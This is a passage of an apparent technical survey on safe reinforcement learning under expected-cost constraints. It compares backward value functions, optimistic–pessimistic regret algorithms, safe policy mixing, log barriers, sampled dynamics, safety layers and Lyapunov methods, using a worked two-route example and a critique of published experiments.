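If this holds at every state, the agent can replace the old policy with the new one, one step at a time, as in ordinary policy iteration, without lowering the value. Since total reward is bounded, the values converge.

This argument requires the old policy to satisfy the program at every state, which Satija and colleagues assume without proof. A policy that is feasible from the start state may not do so. In the two-route example, the best feasible policy fails the condition at B. The agent has only one action there, so the program has no solution and there is no next policy to compare with the old one.

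The theorem is still false if the program skips the states where the agent has no choice. Suppose the junction records the route taken, the budget is 6, and the agent goes quick with probability 0.6 after either route. After B the past cost is 4, so the program lowers the probability to 0.2, and the expected reward from B falls from 6 to 2. After A it raises the probability to 1, and the gain there offsets the loss after B. With a budget of 7, the gain is too small to do so. An agent that goes quick with probability 0.8 after either route then meets the limit exactly and earns 8, but the program changes the probabilities to 1 after A and 0.4 after B, which lowers the reward to 7.

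Starting from a policy that satisfies the program is not enough either. "Always slow" satisfies it at every state the agent reaches, but any update that makes the agent go quick produces a policy that does not. The program checks the new policy against the old policy's values, but applying the theorem again requires the new policy to pass with its own values.

### The start, the estimates and the end point

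Theorem 3.1 guarantees that the next policy is feasible only if the current one is, so the agent must start with a feasible policy. Satija and colleagues started their experiments with random policies, had to add recovery updates, and concede that complete safety is impossible without some prior knowledge. They see an advantage over the Lyapunov method because theirs only requires successive policies to be close, whereas the Lyapunov guarantee depends on how close the starting policy is to the optimal one.

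Both theorems also assume exact values. For Theorem 3.1 the agent needs only D(x0), its expected cost, but if it underestimates this value, it may exceed the budget by up to the same amount after the update. It can guard against this by using an upper bound on the cost, but it then needs fresh episodes to establish the bound for each new policy.

The policies may also converge to one that earns less reward than the best feasible policy. Satija and colleagues acknowledge this but leave the size of the gap open. In the two-route example, the gap is the whole reward of 6.

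### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

Later work on expected-cost limits does not assume exact values. The agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities and must keep every policy it runs feasible with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. The usual measure of efficiency is regret, the total reward the agent loses during learning compared with running the best feasible policy throughout. If regret grows like √K over K episodes, the average loss per episode halves each time K quadruples.

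Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that some algorithms with zero total violation can still exceed the limit in some episodes, because episodes below the limit cancel those above it. For example, a two-route agent that alternates between always taking the slow route and always taking the quick one has a mean cost of 5.5, which is within the budget, but every second policy it runs has a cost of 8. A stricter measure counts only the episodes above the limit, and the strictest requirement is that no episode exceeds it.

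*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) met this requirement with √K regret, which Yu and colleagues credit as the first such result. Its algorithm, OptPess-LP, estimates the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from past episodes. The margin of error of each estimate shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits. The algorithm adds a multiple of this margin to the rewards, which encourages unfamiliar actions, and another multiple to the costs, which discourages actions that might have a high cost. It then picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the budget.

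Early in training, the margins may be so wide that no policy passes. The agent therefore needs to know one policy that is strictly within the budget, and that policy's expected cost, c0. It runs this policy until the policy's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between c0 and d0. In the two-route example, the agent would keep going slow until it could bound the cost of going slow by 4.5.

OptPess-LP solves one linear program for all states together, so it doesn't need the per-state conversion. Its regret is proportional to 1/(d0 − c0), so a known policy just inside the budget helps little. Later algorithms kept this form but reduced the dependence on problem size. *DOPE* (2021) added optimism about the transition model, which cut the regret bound by a factor of the square root of the number of states. Yu and colleagues cut it by a further factor of the square root of the episode length.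 Their bound has the best possible dependence on episode length when the known policy's unspent budget is a constant fraction of that length.

These algorithms handle each state separately, which is impractical when there are many states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to problems where values are linear in a fixed set of features, using an algorithm whose computation does not grow with the number of states. The agent runs the known safe policy only when it is not yet confident of that policy's safety. In the simpler one-step problem that the paper analyses first, the number of such runs grows only with the logarithm of K.

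### Mixing in a known safe policy

The strongest result so far comes from Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*. In their setting, rewards may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, while costs come from a fixed unknown distribution. The agent knows a safe policy and an upper bound β on its expected cost, with β below d0. Before each episode it also has a candidate policy and an upper bound w on the candidate's cost. If w exceeds the budget, the agent runs the safe policy with probability

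λ = (w − d0) / (w − β)

and the candidate otherwise. The expected cost of the mixture is at most λβ + (1 − λ)w, which equals d0.

Suppose going slow has a known cost of 3 and the two-route agent is testing the candidate policy "always quick". The only initial bound on the candidate's cost is the maximum episode cost, so w = 10, λ = 4/7 and the agent goes quick in 43% of episodes. The true expected cost is then about 5.1. As data accumulate, w falls towards the candidate's true cost of 8 and λ falls towards 0.4. The share of quick episodes therefore rises towards 60%, which is the best feasible policy.

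The guarantee applies to the mixture before the random draw, so even a limit that holds "in every episode" limits only the expected cost. Once the draw selects "always quick", that episode's expected cost is 8.

A safe policy close to the limit slows exploration. If the agent knew only a policy with a cost of 5.5, it could try the candidate in just 11% of episodes at first. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, therefore spends its early episodes looking for a safer policy to fall back on. It keeps an optimistic estimate of ρ, the largest margin below the budget that any policy achieves, and a pessimistic estimate of the margin of the policy it is testing. It stops searching when the pessimistic estimate reaches half the optimistic one. If the original safe policy has margin m, the regret over K episodes is about

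√K / ρ + 1 / (mρ)

leaving out logarithms and the size of the problem. The small initial margin m affects only a one-off cost, whereas in the earlier bounds it multiplied the √K term.

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm with the same safety guarantee can improve on this dependence on K, m and ρ, except by logarithmic factors. For the one-off loss, they construct two environments that differ in which of two rewarding actions has the lower cost. A policy that is safe in both can take these actions with a probability of only about m/ρ, so the agent learns slowly which environment it is in and loses reward in the meantime. This part of the loss comes from having to stay safe while learning.

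Allowing small violations of the cost limit does not necessarily make learning faster. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) describes an algorithm with a safety margin that shrinks over time. Its total violation stays nearly constant however long it trains, but its regret bound grows as the number of episodes to the power 5/6. For a million episodes, that power is 100,000, while the square root is 1,000. In return, the latest policy converges, not just an average of the policies.

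### Keeping away from the boundary

All the zero-violation algorithms above build a model of the environment. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, instead adjust a policy's parameters directly, with an algorithm called LB-SGD from *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In the notation used here, the agent maximises

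V(x0) + η log( d0 − D(x0) )

where η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the expected cost approaches the budget, so an agent that starts inside the limit and takes small enough steps stays inside.

In the two-route example, this expression is 10p + η log(3 − 5p), and it is largest at p = 0.6 − η/10. With η = 1, the agent settles at p = 0.5 and earns 5. With η = 0.1, it settles at 0.59 and earns 5.9. The barrier lowers the agent's reward by exactly η, which matches the first term in Ni and Kamgarpour's general bound.

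The gradient of the logarithm is hard to estimate near the limit because it includes a division by the unspent budget, which magnifies small errors. The number of episodes needed for an accurate estimate can grow as the inverse fourth power of the unspent budget. LB-SGD therefore computes a lower bound on the unspent budget at each update and shortens its step as that bound shrinks. Every policy is then feasible with high probability. After roughly ε⁻⁶ samples, the final policy is within about ε of optimal, plus an error that depends on how rich the class of policies is. Making ε ten times smaller takes about a million times as many samples. The leading policy-gradient method that Ni and Kamgarpour compare with LB-SGD needs about ε⁻⁴ samples, so the same reduction takes about ten thousand times as many, but that method keeps only the average violation at zero.

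The guarantee requires a safe starting policy and two other conditions. First, whenever the policy is close to one or more limits, some change to its parameters must move it away from all of them. Second, the policy must keep exploring, in a technical sense that the common softmax policies violate as they become deterministic. In a grid-world test, LB-SGD stayed within the limit without manual tuning of its step size, while two rival methods did so only after such tuning.

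### Planning against many possible worlds

Robots have continuous states, so counting visits to each state is not an option. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, model the unknown dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a prediction and a margin of error at every point. Before training, the agent draws a finite set of possible dynamics from the model. As data arrive, it trims each one to fit the current margins of error. Before each episode, it picks the policy with the highest predicted reward that satisfies two kinds of condition:

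- In every sampled version of the dynamics, the expected cost is below the budget by a fixed safety margin.
- The policy passes through enough uncertain territory to teach the agent something.

When no policy satisfies both, the agent stops exploring and keeps the best policy that satisfies the cost condition.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the agent runs is feasible. With the same probability, it stops after finitely many episodes with a policy within a chosen ε of the best one it could safely reach. The guarantee covers only reachable policies because the safe policies may form disconnected regions, and the agent can find only those it can reach from its starting policies through gradual changes that stay safe by a small margin throughout.

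The assumptions are demanding. The noise must be Gaussian, and the true dynamics must differ from a known prior model by at most a known amount B, in a measure that also limits how rough the difference can be. At least one policy must be safe, with margin Δ, under all the dynamics the prior allows. The analysis of the stopping time also requires a smooth prior model and uncertainty that shrinks quickly enough with data.

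The safety proof needs one of the sampled dynamics to be very close to the true dynamics, and the required closeness depends on the square of the episode length, as in Theorem 3.1. With one state dimension, 200 steps, a maximum cost of 10 and a starting policy whose cost is 10 below the limit, the sample can differ from the truth by at most 0.0025% of the noise's standard deviation. The number of samples that guarantees such a match rises exponentially with the number of state dimensions. With B = 2 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires at least 8,900 samples in four dimensions and 1.4 billion in ten, before accounting for how close the match must be. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, so the experiments support the idea more than the guarantee.

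In simulation, the agent learned to swing up a pendulum and to balance a pole on a cart. It stayed within the limit at every iteration over five runs of each task and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked the limit only under the average prediction broke the limit on both tasks. A remote-controlled race car also learned to drive around an obstacle, starting from a data set of earlier drives. It improved on its initial policy and kept its collision costs within the limit in three runs, while a version that used only the average cost estimate had higher costs. The car's agent used an ensemble of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process, so the theorems do not cover it.

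*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* also gives a guarantee for continuous dynamics, but its analysis assumes that the optimal policy's cost is strictly below the limit. The two-route example violates this assumption because its best policy uses the whole budget.

### What the agent must know in advance

| Method | Knowledge needed before learning | Policies kept feasible | Quality of the result |
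|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps (Satija and colleagues) | A feasible policy, exact expected costs, Dmax and T | All | Unknown gap to the best policy |
| Optimism and pessimism (Liu and colleagues) | A strictly feasible policy and its cost; a finite set of states | All, with high probability | Regret of order √K |
| Safe mixing (Zuo and Stradi) | A strictly feasible policy and an upper bound on its cost; a finite set of states | All, with high probability | Best possible regret in K and the margins |
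| Log barrier (Ni and Kamgarpour) | A strictly feasible policy; bounds on how sharply the policy responds to its parameters | All, with high probability | Near-optimal if the policy class is rich enough |
| Sampled dynamics (Vignola and colleagues) | A prior model, a bound on its error, and a policy safe under everything the prior allows | All, with high probability | Near-optimal among policies it can safely reach |

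Every row includes a feasible policy. Yu and colleagues explain that without one, an agent with no information about its environment could hardly satisfy the limit in its first episodes. The policy doesn't have to earn much reward. In the two-route example, "always slow" earns nothing but would still work as a starting point. But someone has to establish that the policy is safe before the agent runs it, using a simulator, earlier data or an understanding of the task.

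If nobody knows such a policy, the agent has to accept some violations. Liu and colleagues give a second algorithm for an agent that knows only that a strictly feasible policy exists and the cost of that policy. Its total violation stays below a constant however many episodes it runs, although episodes below the limit can offset episodes above it in this total. Zuo and Stradi describe an earlier algorithm, CV-OPS, that finds its own safe policy and is judged on a total that includes only the episodes above the limit. The bound on that total grows as 1/ρ⁴, where ρ is the largest margin by which any policy stays below the limit, so halving ρ multiplies the bound by sixteen.

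## How is the method run with neural networks, and did it keep the limit?

Satija and colleagues tested backward value functions on agents that began with random policies and learned with neural networks. The theorems do not cover such agents, so only the experiments can show whether the agents stayed within the budget. An agent enforces the per-state condition differently depending on whether it chooses from a short list of actions or from a continuous range, such as the force to apply at a joint.

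### Eliminating actions that break the limit

If the agent has a short list of actions and a deterministic policy, the linear program at each state reduces to a filter. For each action a, the agent computes

D←(x) + Q_D(x, a) − d(x)

and rules out the action if the result exceeds d0. It then takes the remaining action with the highest Q. Neural networks estimate D←, Q_D and Q, and the cost d(x) comes from the environment.

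The filter cannot mix two actions, so the agent may earn less reward. At junction C of the two-route example, going quick would bring the expected total to 8, so an agent that has always gone slow rules it out and earns nothing. The linear program's policy would go quick 60% of the time. The loss should usually be smaller in a task with many decisions, because the agent can use more of the limit at some states and less at others.

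### A smooth version of the linear program

An agent can keep the option of mixing actions, and still avoid a linear program, by adding a bonus for entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. The problem at state x is now to maximise

sum over a of π(a) Q(x, a) − τ × sum over a of π(a) log π(a)

subject to

sum over a of π(a) Q_D(x, a) ≤ b, where b = d0 + d(x) − D←(x)

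The positive number τ sets the size of the bonus, and b is the budget left for this state and everything after it.

To solve this, put a price λ on each unit of expected cost, subtract λ × (expected cost − b) from the objective, and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

Q(x, a) − λ Q_D(x, a) − τ log π(a) − τ − ν = 0

Here ν is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

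π(a) proportional to exp( [ Q(x, a) − λ Q_D(x, a) ] / τ )

If the policy with λ = 0 is within the limit, the agent uses it. Otherwise, the agent raises λ until the expected cost equals b. Unless all the actions cost the same, expected cost falls steadily as λ rises, so only one value of λ gives an expected cost of b, and a one-dimensional search finds it. Satija and colleagues suggest Newton's method for the search.

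At C, b is 6 + 0 − 2 = 4. With τ = 1 and no penalty on cost, the agent would choose quick 99.995% of the time. A penalty of 1.92 per unit of cost reduces this to 60%, which matches the linear program. As τ approaches zero, the penalty approaches 2, because quick earns 10 more reward than slow and incurs 5 more cost.

The formula in Satija and colleagues' appendix has a minus sign in front of Q, so it would favour the actions with the lowest reward. They adapted it from the 2018 paper by Chow and colleagues, where Q is a cost to minimise and the minus sign is correct. The error did not affect their grid-world experiment, which used the filter.

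### The safety layer

An agent with a continuous range of actions cannot check them one by one, so it can use a safety layer, a final step that moves a proposed action to the nearest one that meets the constraint. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) designed this step in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* for instantaneous constraints on physical quantities, such as the temperature in a data centre or a vehicle's distance from an obstacle.

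Before the agent starts learning its task, a neural network learns how actions change the quantity over one time step. The model is linear in the action:

next value ≈ current value + g(s) · a

The action a is a list of numbers, such as the forces at several joints. The network takes the state s and produces g(s), a list of the same length that gives the effect of each number in the action. Dalal and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task.

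Because the prediction is linear, the permitted actions all lie on one side of a flat boundary. If the policy proposes an action on the wrong side, a short formula gives the nearest permitted action, which lies on the boundary. Dalal and colleagues first tried a general nonlinear network, with a gradient search for the corrected action. This also made actions safe, but the search took a lot of computation, needed careful tuning and could end at a correction that was only locally best.

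In the simulations, an object had to keep its distance from the edges of a region, and the agent with the safety layer never broke a limit during training. The limits included a small margin because a moving object needs room to stop. The formula assumes that at most one limit affects the correction at a time, which was reasonable here because one edge is usually closer than the others.

Dalal and colleagues rely on actions having short-term effects in these physical systems, so a correction now or over the next few steps is enough to prevent a violation. This doesn't hold for a cost budget, since an action may lead to costs a hundred steps later. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) extended the safety layer to limits on a whole trajectory by projecting onto a condition derived from a Lyapunov function, an upper bound on future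 cost. Satija and colleagues project onto the condition derived from the backward value function.

### Working through one projection

Let μ0 be the action that the policy proposes at x, and let g be the gradient of Q_D at μ0, which gives the change in expected cost per unit change in each component of the action. For an action μ close to μ0, the condition is approximately

D←(x) + Q_D(x, μ0) + g · (μ − μ0) − d(x) ≤ d0

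The nearest action that satisfies it is

μ* = μ0 − λg, where λ = max( 0, [ D←(x) + Q_D(x, μ0) − d(x) − d0 ] / (g · g) )

The numerator is the amount by which the expected total cost exceeds the budget. If there is no excess, λ is zero and the action stays as it is.

Suppose the budget is 20, the backward value is 12, the proposed action has a cost Q-value of 11, and the current state costs 1. The expected total is 12 + 11 − 1 = 22, which is 2 over the budget. If the gradient g is (3, 4), then g · g = 9 + 16 = 25, and λ = 2/25 = 0.08. The safety layer shifts the action by −0.08 × (3, 4) = (−0.24, −0.32). This lowers the expected cost by 3 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.32 = 2, which brings the total back to 20.

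The result is exact only if Q_D is linear between the two actions. If Q_D curves upwards with a second derivative of 5 in this direction, the corrected action has an expected total of 20.4, which is still over the budget.

A small gradient causes a larger error. With a gradient of (0.03, 0.04), the same excess of 2 would require a shift of (−24, −32), far outside the range of most motors and the region where the linear approximation is accurate. Gradients this small arise when the agent's next action hardly affects its future cost. At B in the two-route example, where the agent has no choice, the formula would divide by zero.

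The agents in these experiments also draw each action from a normal distribution. Satija and colleagues project the mean of the distribution and do not change its spread. When the projected mean lies on the boundary, half of the draws fall on the side where the cost exceeds the limit. A constraint on expected cost allows this because, under the linear approximation, the lower-cost draws balance the higher-cost ones, but a constraint that must hold almost surely would not allow it.

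### The training loop

Satija and colleagues built the method into A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm. In such algorithms, one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their value. Their version has an actor and three critics, which estimate future reward, future cost and past cost. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Twenty copies of the agent each act for a short stretch of an episode. At every step, the safety layer corrects the actor's proposed mean, and the agent draws an action around the corrected mean.
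2. Working from the end of the stretch to its beginning, the algorithm adds up rewards and costs to get targets for the two forward critics. The critics' own estimates stand in for everything after the stretch.
3. If the current policy is feasible, the actor raises the probability of actions that earned more reward than the critic expected. If the policy is infeasible, the actor ignores reward and makes a recovery update, which shifts probability away from actions that led to high cost.
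4. Working from the beginning of the stretch to its end, the algorithm adds up costs to get targets for the backward critic, whose own estimate stands in for everything before the stretch.

Suppose three states in a row cost 1, 0 and 2. The backward critic's estimate just before them is 5, and the forward estimate just after them is 4. Without discounting, the targets for past cost are 6, 6 and 8, and the targets for future cost are 7, 6 and 6. Adding the two targets at each state and subtracting the state's own cost gives 12 every time, which is the cost of the whole episode.

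The recovery update is necessary because the agent may start over budget or drift over it, and the small-step theorem doesn't apply there. Satija and colleagues took the update from earlier work, including the 2019 paper by Chow and colleagues. The agent keeps running over-budget policies until enough updates have brought the cost within the limit.

The safety layer also needs time to become useful. Dalal and colleagues' model describes the physics of one time step, so the agent can learn it in advance and keep it. But expected past and future costs depend on the policy, which changes with every update. At the start of training the critics are untrained, so the corrections that the safety layer computes from them are close to arbitrary.

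### The grid world

The first experiment used the 200-step grid-world task, in which the budget of 20 allows the agent to enter two pits. The grid had 12 × 12 cells, each with a 30% chance of being a pit. The agent started in one corner and had to reach a goal on the opposite side. It earned 1,000 for reaching the goal and lost 1 per time step. One move in twenty was random, regardless of the agent's choice. Satija and colleagues trained each agent for 200,000 episodes and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. They compared the action filter with a Lyapunov agent and an unconstrained one.

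The budget was hard to meet. An agent that ignored the pits and took a direct route, which has about 17 steps on average, would cross about five pits, at a cost of 50. An agent moving at random for all 200 steps would enter roughly 60 pits, at a cost of 600.

The agent with backward value functions kept to the limit better than the Lyapunov agent but earned a somewhat lower return. It exceeded the limit very early in training, which Satija and colleagues attribute to the random starting policy. They regard the lower return as an expected result of keeping the agent safe. Longer routes can explain only a small part of any drop in return, because a detour of 50 steps lowers the reward by 5%. A large drop in average return would mean that the agent failed to reach the goal in some episodes.

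The curves show average costs, which Satija and colleagues measured by evaluating the current policy after every 1,000 episodes and then smoothed. A curve below 20 therefore does not rule out brief violations between evaluations or individual episodes with costs above 20. During training, the agent also took some random actions to explore, and the filter did not apply to those.

### The simulated robots

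Three further tasks used simulated robots with continuous actions:

| Task | Reward | Cost | Steps | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Gather | 10 for each of two apples | 1 for each of eight bombs | 15 | 4 |
| Safe-Cheetah | Running fast | 1 per step above a speed of 1 | 200 | 50 |
| Point-Circle | Moving anticlockwise around a circle of radius 15 | 1 per step outside a strip 5 wide | 65 | 10 |

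In Point-Circle the safe strip runs through the centre of the circle, so the agent has to spend most of any full lap outside it. In Safe-Cheetah the budget lets the robot break the speed limit in a quarter of its steps.

Satija and colleagues ran each task with 10 seeds, once with A2C and once with PPO, an actor-critic algorithm that restricts how much each update can change the policy. With A2C, their agent stayed within the limit for most of training on all three tasks, much more reliably than the Lyapunov agent. On Point-Circle it exceeded the limit at the start, as it had in the grid world.

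With PPO, the agent broke the limit on Point-Circle. Some runs ended with a good policy within the limit, while others exceeded it and never recovered, so the average curve does not represent either group. Satija and colleagues call for better recovery methods but do not establish why these runs failed. One possible reason is that an agent far outside the strip cannot get back before the episode ends, so it incurs a cost of 1 per step whatever it does. Every action would then have the same future cost, and the recovery update would have no lower-cost action to favour.

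They also tried PPO with a delayed copy of the policy, which supplied the cost estimates and pulled each new action towards the old one. Compliance was similar on Point-Gather and Safe-Cheetah. They did not report results for this version on Point-Circle, where a remedy was most needed.

For each algorithm, Satija and colleagues trained with and without recovery updates and reported the better result. They did the same with the true budget and one 20% smaller. The smaller budget helped only on Safe-Cheetah, so the agent there trained against a limit of 40. They also searched over nine learning rates. Such tuning is normal in simulation, but on a real robot each combination would be a separate training run with its own violations, and the designer wouldn't know in advance which one was safest.

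The Lyapunov agent's poor results are also less certain than they appear from the curves. In their own 2019 experiments, Chow and colleagues found that Lyapunov agents quickly brought the cost below the limit on the same three tasks. Some of their limits were tighter, at 7 instead of 10 on Point-Circle and 2 instead of 4 on Point-Gather with PPO. They did not use A2C, the algorithm with which Satija and colleagues found the largest difference. How well either method keeps the limit evidently depends a good deal on the implementation.

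### Where the experiments depart from the theory

The theory adds up costs without discounting, but the agents discounted them by 1% per step, to match the methods they were compared with. This makes little difference in a 15-step task like Point-Gather, but in a 200-step task it can greatly understate the total cost. Suppose the cheetah breaks the speed limit in half of its steps, spread evenly over the episode. Its true cost is 100, twice the budget of 50, but the discounted cost from the start state is 43, so the start state satisfies the condition.

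The check is strictest in the middle of the episode, where the discounted past and future costs add up to 63, so it detects the excess there. But a cheetah that speeds in 39% of its steps would pass the check throughout the episode, even with perfect critics, at a true cost of 78. Under the smaller training limit of 40, a cheetah could still pass with a true cost of 62. This may be why the smaller limit helped on Safe-Cheetah, which is by far the longest of the three robot tasks. The published curves use undiscounted costs and would show such an excess, so discounting weakens the guarantee more than the experimental result.

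The agents also did not take the tiny steps that the feasibility theorem requires. The grid-world agent switched an action's probability from 0 to 1 in a single update. PPO restricts the size of its updates, but the restriction does not tighten as the policy approaches the budget.

The random starting policies are another departure. Yang and colleagues, who learn the whole distribution of past cost, prove a bound that does not require the previous policy to be feasible. If the new policy satisfies their per-state conditions and changes no action's probability by more than a fraction δ, its expected cost is at most d0 / (1 − δ) plus a remainder, where d0 is the budget. The remainder vanishes as δ goes to zero, provided the policy also responds smoothly to the past cost. With δ = 0.05 and a budget of 20, the first term is about 21. The per-state conditions do contribute to this guarantee, but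 if the agent is far over its budget, there may be no policy this close to its current one that satisfies them.

Finally, neural networks only approximate the values. Every check adds an estimate of past cost to an estimate of future cost, and if both are too low, the errors add up. The smaller cost budget used in training gives some protection, but the theory gives no rule for how small it should be.

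### Tests by other researchers

Pankayaraj and Varakantham (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems*, tested the method on tasks where the agent must find a long, roundabout route before it earns anything. It did badly on all of them, though in different ways:

- **Four Rooms.** The short route to the goal is full of pits that cost 10 each, and the budget is 30. The agent exceeded the budget, as did a Lyapunov agent.
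- **Grid with a key.** The agent earns 5,000 if it collects a key before reaching the goal and 1,000 if it does not. With budgets of 60 and 90, it stayed within the limit but earned far less than the best method.
- **Puddle.** The agent moves through a continuous space and pays 10 for each step in a puddle, with a budget of 20. Once the limit took effect, it never reached the goal.

Pankayaraj and Varakantham attribute the failures to errors in the estimated costs, which are harder to learn over long tasks with several stages. If the critics overestimate the cost of the safe route, the agent rules it out and never collects the experience that would correct the error. Underestimates let the agent exceed the cost limit. Such errors would explain both kinds of failure, although Pankayaraj and Varakantham did not measure them directly.

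Their own method, HiLiTE, also uses backward value functions, but it has two levels. The upper level chooses a sequence of subgoals and applies the budget to those choices. The lower level moves the agent to each subgoal and treats cost as a penalty. The upper level makes far fewer decisions per episode, so its cost estimates span fewer steps. In Four Rooms, HiLiTE stayed within the budget and got as much reward as an unconstrained two-level agent. This suggests that the per-state condition can work on such tasks if the estimates are good enough. But HiLiTE also chose from a fixed set of subgoals, which gave it information about the route that the single-level agents lacked.

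A second test, from the same university and with a shared author, appears in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023). It used an 8 × 8 version of the grid world, with pits that cost between 1 and 1.5 and a total cost limit of 2. Averaged over five runs, the agent with backward value functions converged last and exceeded the limit. The Lyapunov agent earned more reward, but its cost was over twice the limit. The paper's own two methods, Safe DQN and Safe SAC, were within the limit after 1,000 episodes.

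On a puddle task with a limit of 8 steps in the water, the backward-value agent's reward began to fall once its cost estimates became accurate, and it ended below Safe SAC's. Safe SAC also had a better score and a lower cost when a simulated car had to merge into motorway traffic. However, Safe DQN, also one of the newer methods, never reached the goal in the puddle task and failed at merging.

These tests are independent of Satija and colleagues, but they come from one research group, which was promoting a competing method and had every reason to tune it well. Satija and colleagues had the same incentive when they compared their own method with the Lyapunov agent. The grid-world results are the hardest to reconcile because the tasks are so similar. Training time may account for some of the difference in outcomes, since the original agents trained for 200,000 episodes.

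Safe SAC applies nearly the same per-state condition as the backward-value agent. The main change is that it replaces the average past cost, D←(x), with the actual cost of the episode so far, which it includes in the state. The check then uses one estimate instead of two. Jiang and colleagues also added a penalty for episodes that go over the budget and used a different learning algorithm, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement comes from knowing the actual cost.

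## How do Lyapunov functions make the conversion?

The backward-value condition compares the expected cost of a whole episode with the budget at every state, which rules out the best policy in the two-route example. The method of Chow and colleagues applies the budget only at the start state. At every other state, the agent compares its new choice with that of a policy it already knows to be feasible, and the new choice may raise the expected cost by only a small allowance.

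The method takes its name from control theory, where a Lyapunov function acts like a physical system's energy. If engineers can show that the function never rises from one moment to the next, they can draw conclusions about the system's whole motion without tracing it. Researchers have used Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning since 2002, mostly to keep controlled machines stable, but they had to design each function by hand. Chow and colleagues first applied the idea to a CMDP's cost budget and showed how to compute the function.

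### An upper bound that cannot rise

The agent starts with a feasible policy, called the baseline. A Lyapunov function L gives every state a number, zero or more, that meets three conditions:

- At the start state, L(x0) ≤ d0.
- Once the episode has ended, L is zero.
- At every other state, if the agent follows the baseline, d(x) + average of L(x′) ≤ L(x).

The baseline's own cost value function D meets all three, so at least one Lyapunov function always exists.

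A new policy is permitted if it satisfies the last inequality at every state, with the average now taken over its own actions. Any such policy is feasible. L is at most d0 at the start, so the inequality keeps the expected cost of the first step plus the expected L of the next state at or below d0. The same holds after two steps, because the inequality also applies at the next state, where L bounds the expected cost of the second step plus the expected L that follows. Repeating this to the end of the episode, where L is zero, shows that the expected total cost is at most d0.

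L sets an allowance for future cost at each state. The state's cost plus the average value of L at the next state can't exceed L at the current state. Since L stays fixed during the update, the agent can change its behaviour at any number of states at once. The backward-value condition doesn't allow this, so it needed a separate limit on the size of each update.

### Where the allowance comes from

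If L is simply the baseline's D, the agent may switch only to choices that cost no more than the old ones. To make room for improvement, Chow and colleagues add an auxiliary cost ε(x) to each state. This is a fictitious charge, zero or more, and L(x) becomes the expected total of real and auxiliary costs from x onward under the baseline. L(x0) must still be at most d0, so

sum over x of N(x) ε(x) ≤ d0 − D(x0)

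where N(x) is the expected number of visits to x in an episode. The right-hand side is the unspent budget.

Let Q_L(x, a) be the expected total of both kinds of cost if the agent takes action a at x and then follows the baseline. The condition on a new policy π′ then becomes

sum over a of [ π′(a | x) − π(a | x) ] Q_L(x, a) ≤ ε(x)

where π is the baseline. The new choice at x may therefore add at most ε(x) to the expected total. The baseline always passes, because the left-hand side is then zero.

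The unspent budget must still be divided among the states. Chow and colleagues propose a linear program that maximises the sum of ε(x) over all states. Its solution puts the whole allowance on the state with the fewest expected visits, where each unit of ε uses the least budget. This can put the allowance where the agent can't use it. If the two-route agent always goes slow, it never visits the state after quick, so ε there has no upper limit and the program has no finite solution. If that state is left out, the program puts an allowance of 6 on A or B. The agent has no choice to make at A or B, and its allowance at C is zero, so it keeps choosing slow forever.

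The simpler version gives every state the same auxiliary cost:

ε = (d0 − D(x0)) / expected episode length

Chow and colleagues use this version in their learning algorithms. It also accounts for actions that prolong the episode. If an action adds two steps on average, Q_L rises by 2ε, because each extra step adds an auxiliary charge of ε.

### The two-route example

The first update starts from "always slow", which leaves 6 − 3 = 3 of the budget unspent. Dividing this by the four steps in an episode gives ε = 3/4. At C, going quick with probability p adds 5p to the expected cost. The condition is 5p ≤ 3/4, so the update allows quick with probability at most 0.15.

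The table shows a check of the new policy at every state. The last column is the state's cost plus the average L of the next state. This sum must not exceed the state's own L.

| State | D, always slow | Steps left | L | Cost plus next L, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5.25 |
| A | 1 | 3 | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 7.25 | 6.5 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| After quick | 6 | 1 | 6.75 | 6 |
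| After slow | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 1 |

At B, L is 7.25, which is above the budget of 6. This is allowed because the budget applies only at the start, where the low cost of episodes through A offsets the high cost of those through B. The backward-value condition has no such offset, so at its second update it had no solution at B. The Lyapunov condition always has a solution. A state where the agent has no choice meets the condition automatically, since its old and new action probabilities are the same.

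The new policy has a cumulative cost of 3.75, which is 2.25 below the limit. The next ε is 0.5625, which raises p to 0.2625. Each update closes a quarter of the remaining gap between p and 0.6, so the agent approaches the best feasible policy without exceeding the limit. After 17 updates, p is within 1% of 0.6.

Progress is slow because the agent can use its allowance only at C, so the allowance at the other three steps goes unused. Placing the whole allowance of 3 at C would permit p = 0.6 in a single update. But to place it well, the designer has to know in advance which decisions are worth the extra cost.

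### Safe policy iteration

Chow and colleagues build this update into an algorithm called safe policy iteration, which starts from a feasible policy and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the reward and cost values of the current policy.
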